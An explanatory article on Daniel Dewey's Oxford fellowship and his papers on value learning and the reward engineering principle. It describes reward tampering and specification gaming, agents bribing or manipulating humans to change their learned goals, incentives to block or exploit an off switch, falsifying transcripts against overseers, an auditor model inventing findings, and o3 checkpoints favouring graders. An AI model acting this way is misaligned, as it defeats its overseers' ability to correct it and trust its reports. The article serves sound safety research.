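# Daniel Dewey's research on machine superintelligence at Oxford

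## Dewey's post at Oxford and the ideas his papers assume

Daniel Dewey is an AI safety researcher who studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. From 2012 to 2015 he held the Alexander Tamas Research Fellowship on machine superintelligence at the University of Oxford. A superintelligent machine would be far more capable than humans in practically every intellectual field. Most of his writing from those years concerns the goals such a machine would pursue and what people could do if one arrived quickly. He later ran grantmaking on AI risk at the Open Philanthropy Project, an American funder now called Coefficient Giving.

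### The fellowship and its dates

The title of Dewey's post varies between documents. The job advertisement, which Anders Sandberg forwarded to a mailing list in *Oxford - Postdoc Research Fellowship* (2012), has "Alexander Tamas Research Fellowship: Machine Superintelligence and the Future of AI". Dewey's author note in a research agenda by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark has almost the same wording. A shorter version ends at "Machine Superintelligence", and the Oxford Martin School's *Ensuring artificial intelligence benefits humanity* (2015) omits the research subject from the title.

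The advertisement was for a three-year fixed-term post in the Faculty of Philosophy, paying £29,099 to £39,107 a year. The holder would study the impacts, risks and foundations of machine intelligence over the long term, and would not develop specific AI applications. Three overlapping bodies were involved in the post: the Oxford Martin School, an interdisciplinary school within the university; the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the research group where Dewey worked; and the Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, to which the post belonged. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study very large questions about humanity's future, and he also directed the programme.

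Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, puts the School's funding for the Programme at £1.2 million, with a further £225,000 from a private donor he does not identify. Alexander Tamas, a technology investor, is the most likely donor because the fellowship bears his name. In the School's article of January 2015, Dewey listed the fellowship among the ways FHI and its funders had promoted this kind of research, which is consistent with Tamas being the donor but does not confirm it.

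Applications closed on 27 February 2012 and, according to Sandberg's history, FHI hired Dewey that year, so a three-year term would have ended in 2015. The School still listed him as the Tamas fellow on 22 January 2015. Sources differ on when the Programme ended. Sandberg's funding figures stop at 2014, while the School's page *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology* lists the grant as running from 2011 to 2015. The School's date fits better with Dewey's title in January 2015.

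Dewey's next post was at Open Philanthropy, as Program Officer for Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence, the title given in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). On 17 September 2015, GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, was still only "considering a full-time hire" for AI risk, according to its *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015). Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead the project, reported in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, written before June 2016, that Dewey had worked on a trial basis in 2015 and had since joined as a program officer.

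Dewey led the AI programme at first. By about 2020 or 2021 his colleague Nick Beckstead was running it and managing him, as a staff member recalled in *New roles on my team*. Dewey had left by the time Open Philanthropy described him as "formerly" its program officer in a $175,000 grant, apparently the one made in May 2021. *Daniel Dewey AI Alignment Projects 2022* (2022) records a second grant of the same size.

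### Papers and talks

Dewey wrote one of his central papers, *Learning What to Value*, before he held any of these posts. He was then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. According to Burden and colleagues (2023) in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, the institute later turned to the dangers of advanced AI instead and took the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Dates for several of the items below come from the Future of Humanity Institute's list of publications.

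- August 2011: *Learning What to Value*, on agents uncertain about what to value, at a conference on artificial general intelligence in Mountain View, California.
- 2012: *A Representation Theorem for Decisions about Causal Models*, in the proceedings of the same conference series, which met in Oxford that year.
- March 2014: *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle*, at a spring symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence.
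- May 2014: *What could we do about intelligence explosion?*, slides for a talk.
- 2014 or 2015: *Additively Efficient Universal Computers*, a paper in the theory of computation. FHI dates it to 2014 but assigns it to a 2015 conference.
- January 2015: *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark.
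- 2015: *Three areas of research on the superintelligence control problem*, an essay.
- 2016: *Long-Term Strategies for Ending Existential Risk from Fast Takeoff*, a book chapter that he worked on in 2014 and 2015.
- 2017: *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk he gave as program officer.

### FHI around 2013 and 2014

The institute Dewey joined had only recently turned to AI. In its early years it worked largely on the ethics of human enhancement, which it began to wind down around 2010. Bostrom had meanwhile started a book on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out early or loses its long-term potential. Sandberg recalls that the chapter on AI grew too large and became a separate book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in 2014. A study group discussed the drafts, which led to further papers. From 2013 FHI also worked with the reinsurer Amlin on whether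 insurers' shared catastrophe models exposed the entire industry to the same errors, and in the sister Programme Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that automation might threaten 47% of jobs. For technical AI safety FHI had hired two people, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Dewey in 2012. The field was small outside FHI too. The University of Oxford's case study *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance* refers to a "distinct lack" of rigorous academic work before Bostrom's book, though the university wrote it to demonstrate the book's impact and had reason to understate earlier work. Works in Progress, in *AI from superintelligence to ChatGPT*, likewise calls AI risk "a niche concern" in 2014.

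### The vocabulary, with a household robot

Dewey wrote for readers who already knew some AI and decision theory. An *agent* is a system that repeatedly acts on its environment and receives observations from it. For example, a robot that tidies a flat might turn a wheel or close its gripper once a second, and get a reading from its cameras and touch sensors after each action. The full sequence of an agent's actions and observations is its *interaction history*. If a stands for an action and o for an observation, the robot's history after one minute is a₁o₁a₂o₂…a₆₀o₆₀. The robot can base its actions only on this history and what its makers built in. A sock under the sofa that its sensors haven't detected makes no difference to the history.

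*Reward* is a number the agent receives at each step, meant to signal how well it is doing. The robot's makers might mount a ceiling camera that counts the objects on the floor and sends the robot the number by which the count has just dropped. *Reinforcement learning* means building or training an agent to obtain as much total reward as it can, so a plan that brings no reward at first can still be the better one. With ten steps left, the robot could pick up one sock per step for a total reward of 10. Or it could spend nine steps fetching a broom, with no reward, and sweep up twenty toys on the tenth for a reward of 20. Fetching the broom is better unless there is, say, a 60% chance that the cupboard is locked. In that case it yields only 0.4 × 20 = 8 on average, which is less than the 10 from picking up socks.

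A *utility function* assigns a value to each possible outcome or interaction history. An agent receives reward from outside at each step, whereas a utility function is a rule for judging the whole history. Adding up the rewards is one such rule. If the robot shoves the socks under the sofa, the ceiling camera sends the same reward as if it had put them in a drawer. But the robot's own cameras record where the socks went, so its makers could write a utility function that gives the drawer 10 and the sofa 0.

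In the 2000s, it became usual in the study of AI risk to treat an AI system as something that maximises expected reward or utility, which Burden and colleagues point out is an assumption. People are the most generally intelligent species we know of, and they often act on anger or habit, so human-level intelligence does not require maximising anything. It is an open question whether superintelligence does. Dewey's formulas apply only to agents that maximise expected reward or utility.

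A *superintelligence* would have to beat the best human minds in practically every field, including engineering. Tidying ten times faster than any person would not make a robot superintelligent. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine than people can, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. That machine could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". In his 2014 slides Dewey defined it as "fast, repeated self-improvement to super-intelligence". It is also called *fast takeoff*.

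Good's argument is compatible with both fast and slow self-improvement. If the robot's software needs 32 days for its first redesign and half as long for each one after that, any number of redesigns fits into 64 days. If each redesign instead takes 50% longer than the one before, because the easy improvements go first, ten of them take almost ten years. The astronomer Martin Rees, in a book that Burden and colleagues cite, placed the best-known enthusiasts for the idea at or beyond "the visionary fringe". He nonetheless signed the 2015 open letter calling for AI to benefit humanity.

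The *control problem* is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. The University of Oxford frames it more broadly, as how to make superintelligence beneficial to humanity. Makers with bad intentions might solve the narrower problem without solving the broader one.

Burden and colleagues summarise a result by Nate Soares and others on the difficulty of designing a machine with an off switch. Suppose a robot expects a utility of 10 from carrying on with its work, and its designers must decide what utility it gets for being off. If they choose 0, the robot does better by keeping its owner away from the switch. If they choose 20, it does better by smashing plates until the owner reaches for the switch. Choosing 10 leaves the robot indifferent between working and being off, but it also lets the robot use the switch as insurance. A reckless plan with even odds of 16 and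 0 is worth only 8 by itself. If the robot can get itself switched off whenever the plan goes badly, it receives 10 instead of 0 in those cases, so the plan is worth 13 and the robot gambles. This hardly matters in a robot with very limited abilities, but a superintelligence might be able to carry out any of these schemes.

### AIXI

Dewey's formulas adapt AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI is a reinforcement learner with unlimited computing power and almost no built-in knowledge of its surroundings. If it controlled the robot, it would start each step by considering every computer program that might be producing its observations and rewards, which are in effect all the computable theories of how the flat works. It rejects the programs that fail to reproduce the history so far. It then gives each remaining program a weight that halves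 with every extra bit of length, so simpler theories count for more. Finally, it works through every possible future up to some final step, totals the reward in each, and picks the action with the highest expected total, assuming that it will go on choosing well afterwards.

Suppose AIXI is weighing two theories, with unrealistically short programs. In the first, 10 bits long, dust returns every day. In the second, 13 bits long, dust returns only on days when the cat gets in. Each extra bit halves a theory's weight, so the first theory has eight times the weight of the second, and their probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9. Vacuuming now would bring a total reward of 3 if the first theory is right and nothing if the second is. Shutting the cat flap would bring 1 if the first is right and 10 if the second is. The expected reward is 8/9 × 3, about 2.7, for vacuuming and 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 10 = 2 for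 shutting the flap, so AIXI vacuums. Then a day passes with no cat and no dust, which rules out the first theory. If the same two options come up again, AIXI shuts the flap.

In symbols, the value of an action a is

value(a) = Σ P(h | past, a) × R(h)

where the sum runs over possible futures h, "past" is the interaction history so far, P is the probability that comes out of the weighted programs, and R(h) is the total reward in that future.

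No computer can run AIXI, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general method for telling which of them will ever produce an answer. AIXI is therefore a definition of ideal behaviour and not a design. Its programs describe how the flat responds to the robot's actions, but AIXI cannot treat the computer doing its own reasoning as part of the flat. This is a problem if the robot could fall downstairs and break that computer. The formula was useful to Dewey because it separates what the agent expects to happen from how much the agent values it. In *Learning What to Value* he kept the probabilities and replaced R(h).

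## Value learning: an agent uncertain about what to value

In *Learning What to Value*, a six-page paper in the 2011 proceedings, Dewey compares three rules that a very intelligent agent could use to choose its actions. Under each rule, the agent predicts what would follow from each action and scores the predicted futures. The first rule scores a future by its total reward, the second by one fixed utility function, and the third by an average over many utility functions when the agent does not know which is right. Dewey argues that reward is the wrong score for a general AI in the real world and proposes the average instead.

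### An agent that its surroundings can alter

AIXI's formula leaves out the computer that runs it. Dewey started instead from an *agent implementation*, a physical machine that follows a decision rule as long as nothing around it interferes. In a household robot, for example, the computer applies the rule to the recorded history, sends out an action and stores the observation that comes back. If a flood, a child or the robot's own gripper changes the computer, the robot may follow a different rule or none. Its makers also have to take the environment as they find it, so they can't make cheating impossible in a real home the way a programmer can in a chess simulator.

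An agent that understands its own hardware can consider changing its sensors, its source of reward or its goals. Its decision rule determines whether it would choose to make those changes.

### The case against reward

The reward rule is the one AIXI follows. The agent takes the action a with the highest

value(a) = Σ P(h | past, a) × R(h)

where h is now a whole interaction history, the past plus one way it might continue. In words, the agent maximises expected total reward. Dewey's case against building a general AI on this rule runs roughly as follows.

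1. The agent's only goal is reward. It does anything else only because it expects reward from it.
2. The designers want something different, such as a tidy flat. They can connect the two only by arranging for reward to arrive when the flat is tidy.
3. That arrangement consists of cameras, cables, software and people, all of them in a real world that the designers do not fully control.
4. A sufficiently intelligent agent will find ways to get reward without tidying, and will use them if they pay better.

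A reward-maximising agent's goal will often conflict with its designers' goal. Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for each object it puts away, about 200 a day. If it can wire its reward input to report 1 every second, it gets 86,400 a day, and it then has a reason to stop anyone from removing the wire. Obtaining reward by interfering with the process that produces it is called *reward tampering*, or often wireheading. *AIXIjs* (2017), which presents a software demonstration of AIXI-like agents, includes an example of wireheading and calls it "almost by definition" the most rational course for a reward maximiser.

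Whether Premise 4 holds depends on the agent's ability. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) give the example of a chess agent that receives a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, while a sufficiently intelligent one makes its sensors always report the maximum reward. Premise 1 is true of AIXI by definition, but researchers dispute whether it is true of systems trained with reward.

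### One fixed utility function

Dewey's next rule replaces total reward with a utility function U that the designers write in advance:

value(a) = Σ P(h | past, a) × U(h)

Dewey used the term "observation-utility maximiser" for an agent that maximises the expected value of its interaction history, as measured by a single fixed function.

Dewey thought the robot would have no reason to rewrite its own goal. Suppose its utility function gives 10 to a history in which a sock reaches the drawer and 0 to one in which it stays on the floor. The robot could install a new function that gives 1,000 to everything, and then leave the sock on the floor. But it has to evaluate this plan with its current function, which scores the plan at 0, so it puts the sock away. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves this result for agents that modify themselves only when they expect a strict gain. *Self-Modification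 of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) shows how much depends on the agent using its current function to evaluate plans. An agent that scores the future by whatever function it will have by then does have a reason to install the one that gives 1,000 to everything.

Dewey gave a similar answer about sensors. If the robot glues a photograph of a tidy room over its cameras, everything it sees afterwards looks perfect. But the history still includes the gluing, so a utility function of the whole history can give that future a utility of 0. This argument is weaker than the one about goals, because it works only if the designers wrote a function that penalises the trick. A function that depended only on the latest camera image would favour the photograph. Everitt and Hutter acknowledge that some utility functions directly favour this kind of self-deception.

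They also explain that fixed functions are hard to use because someone has to write them by hand, which is difficult for a goal like making people happy. The function may also have to refer to the agent's internal picture of the world, which the designers may be unable to read if the agent is a neural network.

### An average over many utility functions

A value learner starts with a pool of candidate utility functions and treats its experience as evidence about which one is right:

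value(a) = Σ P(h | past, a) × [ Σ P(U | h) × U(h) ]

The inner sum runs over the candidate utility functions. For each possible history, the agent works out how probable each candidate would be given that history, then averages the candidates' scores, weighted by those probabilities. The designers no longer have to know the right function, but they must specify P(U | h), which amounts to saying what counts as evidence about which function is right.

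The agent uses the probabilities it would have at the end of the history, not the ones it has now. *Value learners & wireheading*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates why with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to your home or your office but doesn't know where you are. If the drone uses its present beliefs, the two destinations look equally good, so even a small effort to find out where you are seems wasted. The information has value only if the drone uses the beliefs it will have after finding out.

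The same post points out that the inner sum in Dewey's formula assigns one number to each history, so it is itself a utility function. A value learner is therefore a fixed-utility agent with an elaborate function, and it has the same reason as other such agents to leave its goal alone. It would gain nothing by reprogramming its memory, because it would judge that plan using its current rule for weighing candidate utility functions. Whether the agent is safe then depends on P(U | h).

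### A bribed answer

In an example that is not Dewey's, an agent thinks goals A and B are equally likely to be the right one. Achieving the right goal is worth 10 if it is A and 4 if it is B, and pursuing the wrong one is worth 0. If the agent pursues A without asking, the expected value is ½ × 10 = 5. If it first asks a human who answers honestly, the expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7.

The agent could also bribe the human, at no cost, to say "A". If it discounts the bribed answer, it still gives A even odds and pursues A for an expected 5, so it prefers to ask honestly. If its rule for P(U | h) treats every answer as honest, the agent becomes certain of A and scores the bribe at 10. It then prefers the bribe to the honest question, although the bribe is worth only 5 by the original odds.

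In a footnote, Dewey argued that an agent whose beliefs obey probability theory cannot purposefully shift the probability of a goal. His argument rests on the theorem that, before an observation, the average of the probabilities you might have afterwards equals the probability you have now. An honest answer moves the probability of A from ½ to either 1 or 0 with equal chances, which averages to ½. A bribed answer leaves it at ½ if the agent discounts the answer. But an agent that takes answers at face value knows that a bribe will move the probability from ½ to 1, which violates the theorem.

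This agent need not be breaking any law of probability. The theorem applies to each action separately. The average after asking must equal the probability of A given that the agent asks, and the average after bribing must equal the probability of A given that it bribes. The two probabilities can differ, as they would if bribing the human really made A the right goal. Dewey's claim is correct only if we also assume that the right goal does not depend on what the agent does, and the formula does not supply that assumption.

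Dewey's next paper, *A representation theorem for decisions about causal models* (*Artificial General Intelligence*, 2012), dealt with how an agent should predict the results of its actions. It considers agents whose beliefs take the form of variables linked by functions. In Dewey's example, the season determines both whether it rains and whether a sprinkler is on. To predict what happens if it turns the sprinkler on, the agent replaces the sprinkler's function with the constant "on" and leaves the season alone. Dewey proves that an agent's preferences fit a utility function over such altered models if and only if they meet four conditions: the agent can compare any two acts; its preferences contain no cycles; it is indifferent to how the model describes its own decision process; and it is indifferent between two acts if a single model already contains both as uncaused constants. He thought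 the first two plausible for any agent that cares about outcomes, but he found no general justification for the last two. Applied to the bribe, the method replaces the human's answer with the constant "A" and leaves the right goal at even odds, so the bribe is worth 5. Halpern and Piermont (2024), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Making*, later worked in the other direction and identified a person's causal beliefs from their preferences over interventions.

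### Manipulating the learning process

Dewey's FHI colleague Stuart Armstrong made the missing premise an explicit requirement in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015). The requirement, which he calls "conservation of expected ethics", is that no action may change the expected probability that a given utility function is correct. In his example, an agent thinks it equally likely that baking cakes or killing people is right, and it can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it doesn't ask people which is right, it causes the deaths, for an expected value of ½ × 3 = 1.5. It knows that if it asks, they will say "cake" and it will then bake one cake, for a value of 1, so it doesn't ask. Armstrong's requirement rules this out because an agent that knows what the answer will be must already believe it.

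Armstrong found a loophole in his own condition. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, cake or death, and will learn which is easier before it acts. If it stays at even odds about which is moral, it makes three of the easier one, for an expected value of 1.5. If a reliable source is about to tell it that the harder one is moral, its expected value is only 1, so it avoids listening. Cake and death are still equally likely to be moral overall, so the condition holds. Armstrong therefore strengthened the condition to cover probabilities conditional on any fact, such as "cake is easy". He admitted that it was unclear how to build an agent that meets the stronger version, and that this version might be too strict to be useful.

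Armstrong also criticised Dewey's formula for failing to distinguish worlds that look the same to the agent. For example, a human who wants A and one who wants B produce identical histories after a bribe. This failure matters little if the utility functions depend only on the history, since averaging over the two worlds gives the same total, but it matters a good deal if people care about facts the agent never observes.

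As a fallback, Armstrong proposed compensating an agent for changes of goal. If it expects a utility of 10 from keeping its present goal and 4 from a new one, it receives a constant 6 for switching, so it gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change. Such an agent has no reason to bribe anyone, but it also has no reason to seek honest answers. It would also sacrifice anything it might value later for a tiny gain under its present goal.

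*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) classifies learning processes more finely. A process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function it expects, on average, to learn. It is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, so that the agent can discover it but not affect it. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be open to manipulation. Suppose a fair coin decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Beforehand, the agent can reverse the reward, so that it plays the same side but is rewarded if the other side wins. It does so because losing on purpose is easier than winning. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable even though the agent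 has manipulated it.

They tested this with a simulated child who must become a banker, worth 10, or a doctor, worth 1, and can ask either parent which career is right. Each move subtracts 0.1. The standard agent adopts the goal named by the first parent it asks, and averages the two goals if it asks neither. A "counterfactual" agent pursues the goal the mother would name if asked, which the experimenters also treated as the correct one.

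| Parents' answers | Standard agent, by its own score | Standard agent, by the correct goal | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Parents always agree, either answer equally likely | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the agent knows its mother will say "banker", it still walks over to hear her say so, because only a spoken answer counts. When it knows both parents will say "doctor", it avoids them and takes the banker's money. When the parents may disagree, it asks its father because he is nearer.

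The counterfactual repair works for any learning process. If an agent is told to maximise the reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour's time, it has a reason to write the note itself. Telling it to maximise the reward that person would have written had nobody switched it on removes that reason. *Value learners & wireheading* proposes much the same repair, in which the agent predicts how its values will update by using a model that leaves out its own influence on the updates. The post also suggests testing any design by asking whether the AI would gain from pressing a magic button that rewrites human brains. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the repair requires designers to settle a great deal in advance, including what "asking" and "parent" mean, because a process that people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable.

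Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent's actions instead. They considered Dewey's proposal too vague, and made it concrete by treating reward as evidence about the true utility function, an approach they call *value reinforcement learning*. They prove that without the restriction, the agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward maximiser would. In their chess example, the agent assigns probability two-thirds to losing being worth −1 and one-third to its being worth 1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report 1. Only the less likely utility function fits that evidence, so the agent would become certain of it and therefore values the plan at 1.

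Their solution permits an action only if the probability the agent assigns to observing each reward matches the probability implied by its beliefs about the utility function. If the agent rigs the sensor, it is certain to observe 1, but its beliefs about the goal make that only one-third likely, so the action is forbidden. Under its original beliefs, losing is worth −⅔ + ⅓ = −⅓, so it tries not to lose. The same check would forbid the bribe, which makes the answer "A" certain, because the agent's beliefs about the goals make that answer only 50% likely. In a toy simulation with 20 states, the reward maximiser always chose a corrupted sensor, while under most settings the restricted agent could choose only honest states. The proof covers a single action and a single reward. The solution removes only the agent's incentive to tamper, so accidents and tampering by other people remain possible.

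None of these repairs makes Dewey's formula computable. *Value learners & wireheading* notes that obvious shortcuts can make the agent want to modify itself again. For example, an agent that looks only N steps ahead wants its successor to look N − 1 steps ahead, so that both care about the same stretch of time. The discussion under the post compares this agent to a hedonist who cares only about the next three years and takes out a loan due just after them. In two years he will start worrying about repayment, so his best plan today includes preventing that worry.

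### Value learning in 2026

LessWrong's wiki entry *Value learning* credits Dewey with suggesting the approach in 2011. Everitt and Hutter cite earlier work, from 2000, on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behaviour. Dewey contributed a general rule for acting while the goal is still uncertain.

Robotics researchers now build limited versions of such agents. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot asks a person about the features of a task that the person's earlier teaching left unclear, and explains what each question is about. In simulation, targeting the questions this way beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few. In a user study, the targeting and the explanations each helped, and each made the other more effective. The robot's questions play the same role as the honest question in the bribe example,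 and the work aims to get more information from each answer.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists reasoning about reward uncertainty as future research for systems trained on human preferences. It recommends caution or human review wherever that uncertainty is large, even if the expected reward is high. Dewey's rule does not require this, because it uses only the average. His agent asks the human because asking has an average value of 7, compared with 5 for pursuing A at once. If asking reduced that 7 by more than 2, the agent would pursue A at once and accept an even chance of achieving nothing.

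Manipulation remains a problem in the theory of assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose preferences only that person can see. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets those preferences change from round to round but fixes the whole sequence before the game begins, so the assistant's actions cannot change what the person will want. The paper proves that without this restriction, there are fundamental limits on learning to assist optimally.

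## The reward engineering principle

A value learner would not need reward, but researchers had no practical way to build a general one, while they already had working methods for training agents on reward. *Reinforcement Learning and the Reward Engineering Principle* (Dewey, 2014) argues that as reinforcement-learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that produce the behaviour people want becomes both more important and more difficult. Dewey presented the paper in March 2014 at Stanford, in the AAAI symposium *Implementing Selves with Safe Motivational Systems and Self-Improvement*.

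### Importance and difficulty

The principle contains two claims, and either could be true without the other. If a household robot moves from sorting socks to sorting pills, its reward matters much more but is no harder to write, since each pill still has a correct box. A reward for drawing funny cartoons is hard to write, but mistakes in it would do little harm.

Reward design becomes more important because people have fewer other ways to correct the system. A badly chosen reward makes a chess program play badly, and its programmer notices. A robot that runs a household for a month makes thousands of decisions that nobody reviews, and the reward influences all of them.

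Designing rewards becomes more difficult as agents become more general because a more general agent has more strategies available, and the reward has to rank the good ones above all the bad ones, including those its designers never thought of. OpenAI saw this happen with a boat-racing video game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit the same targets. It didn't finish the race, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. Researchers call this specification gaming, because the agent exploited a gap between the score and the intended goal of winning the race. In reward tampering, an agent alters the score itself.

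Reward design can take several attempts even for a narrow task. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a language model to investigate other models and find bad behaviour. They first rewarded it for findings that looked concerning, then for investigating models in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. A third reward, in which a judge compared two investigations of the same model, worked better, although they also had to mix in harmless models to prevent false alarms. The resulting auditor, built on the small model Haiku 4.5, scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6. Rosu and Wang knew the right answers because they had planted the behaviours themselves, an advantage that designers of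 more general systems often lack.

### How long tampering takes to pay

In this illustration, which is not Dewey's, an honest agent earns a reward of 0.9 per step. A tampering agent earns nothing for 5 steps while it gains access to the reward mechanism, then earns 1 per step. The honest agent is ahead after 20 steps, with 18 to the tampering agent's 15, but they are tied at 45 after 50 steps, and after 100 the tampering agent leads by 95 to 90.

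In general, the break-even point is the number of steps that tampering takes, divided by the difference in reward per step between a successful tamperer and an honest agent. Designers can raise it by increasing the reward for honest work or making tampering slower. If honest work earned 0.99 per step, tampering would earn more only after 500 steps. If instead tampering took 20 steps rather than 5, it would earn more only after 200. An agent that plans far enough ahead would still tamper in both cases. The same agent with the same reward can therefore be safe on short jobs and unsafe on long ones, which is one way autonomy makes reward design harder.

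Inspections help more. Suppose an agent gets no reward if it is caught tampering. Over 100 steps, honesty becomes the better choice once an inspection catches about 5.3% of tampering attempts, and a 10% catch rate is enough for a run of any length. But this assumes that the agent can't interfere with the inspection, and a more capable agent has more ways to do so.

### What changed after 2011

In 2011 Dewey argued that reward was the wrong basis for a general AI acting in the real world. Three years later he asked how people should design rewards. The two positions are compatible because the 2011 argument applied only to sufficiently intelligent agents. If reward design gets harder as agents become more capable, people may be unable to design a suitable reward for a sufficiently capable agent, which is close to his 2011 conclusion.

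The later claim is weaker, because "more difficult" does not mean "impossible", but it is more useful to someone training an agent with reward who has no value learner to use instead. Dewey retracts none of his earlier argument, which shows that he was asking a different question and had not changed his view.

### Christiano's reward engineering problem

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took the term from Dewey and widened its meaning. In Arbital's *Reward engineering*, he uses it for research on replacing a hard-to-optimise objective with a more convenient one defined by a machine-learning system. For example, a program can learn to produce realistic pictures if it is rewarded when a second program mistakes them for real ones. The second program is trained to tell the two apart.

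Christiano also posed a narrower question, the reward engineering problem. An agent, A, does a task and leaves a transcript. An evaluation of the transcript produces a reward, and A learns to get a high reward. The designers can consult an overseer, H, who makes good decisions and is smarter than A, as often as they like. The question is how to design the evaluation so that A gets the most reward by making good decisions too.

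He knew of three basic approaches. The difficulties and examples below are illustrations.

- *Direct supervision.* H scores what A did, or compares two attempts, as the judge does in Rosu and Wang's third reward. This is hard when the result does not reveal how A produced it. If the task is to make an original drawing, A could copy an obscure one and disguise it, and H might need as much effort to find the source as to draw something new.
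- *Imitation.* H does the task, and A earns reward for behaving so similarly that nobody can tell them apart. But A is less capable than H. If H carries four glasses in one hand, a clumsier robot that copies H will drop them, when it could have made four safe trips.
- *Inverse reinforcement learning.* The designers watch H, infer a reward function that would explain its behaviour, and have A maximise that function. If H never breaks a plate in the demonstrations, the inferred function may not record that breaking plates is bad.

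Christiano acknowledged that evaluating everything A does might take too many resources, so a working system would also have to learn from unscored episodes.

Assuming that H is smarter than A makes the problem manageable, but it rules out the case that most concerned Dewey, because no person is smarter than a superintelligence. Christiano's wider programme tries to build a stronger overseer at each stage, for example by giving a person many AI assistants. This works only if the combined overseer remains smarter than the agent in training and sees an accurate transcript, which a tampering agent would have reason to falsify.

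### Loosemore's objection

At the same symposium, Richard Loosemore criticised scenarios in which a machine pursues its goal in an absurd way. In his paper *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, programmers tell an AI to make people happy, and it forces everyone onto a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. Loosemore thought this machine incoherent because it is clever enough to overpower humanity yet ignores overwhelming evidence that its programmers meant something else. He argued that a system that handled evidence this badly would never become that intelligent.

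The usual reply to Loosemore is that an agent can understand what its designers want without having any reason to do it. In Dewey's argument, the agent acts only for reward. Learning that its designers disapprove of tampering helps it predict when they will interfere, but their disapproval gives it no reason to refrain unless it leads to less reward. Loosemore's argument works better against the idea of a machine that tries to follow an instruction and misreads it.

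He later raised a second objection to the idea that one reward mechanism could control an entire mind. *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?* argues that real-world control policies are gigantic, may involve actions spanning years, and are "explosively numerous", so an agent could not find good ones by trial and error. This is a serious problem for an agent that starts from nothing, but today's language models learn a great deal from text before reinforcement learning begins, so that training mostly selects among abilities they already have. This weakens the objection, but it also means that modern systems are unlike the agent in Dewey's formula, which aims to maximise reward from the start.

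### Whether reward becomes the goal

Other researchers object that reward shapes a trained system without becoming its goal. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program called a *grader* scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The model need not represent the score at all. In the extreme case described in *Physics of RL*, it just memorises a table of good actions for every situation it meets in training.

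On this view, the tampering agent above needs an explanation, because tampering brings no reward until all five steps are complete. A model that has never completed them has had no training that favours them. It would tamper only if it stumbled on the full sequence during training, or if it had learned to think about reward and plan for it.

A model that aims to satisfy its grader looks identical to one that aims to serve its developers as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believe. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents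 with the preferences reversed. They call a model *reward-seeking* if it follows the grader's preference in both cases. They avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognise a test.

Documents about a single authority had not worked in preliminary experiments. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured a certain coding style and adopted it, inferring that the leadership would want to obey the law. Setting two authorities against each other removed this ambiguity. Højmark and colleagues then tested the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method usually identified the right authority, but on three of four tests the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. They attributed this partly to weak training and partly to the fact that the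 original model already favoured the grader.

They then examined four saved versions, or checkpoints, of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The documents described harmless choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often, but their choices in conflicts between the other authorities changed little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and results were mixed on the other two.

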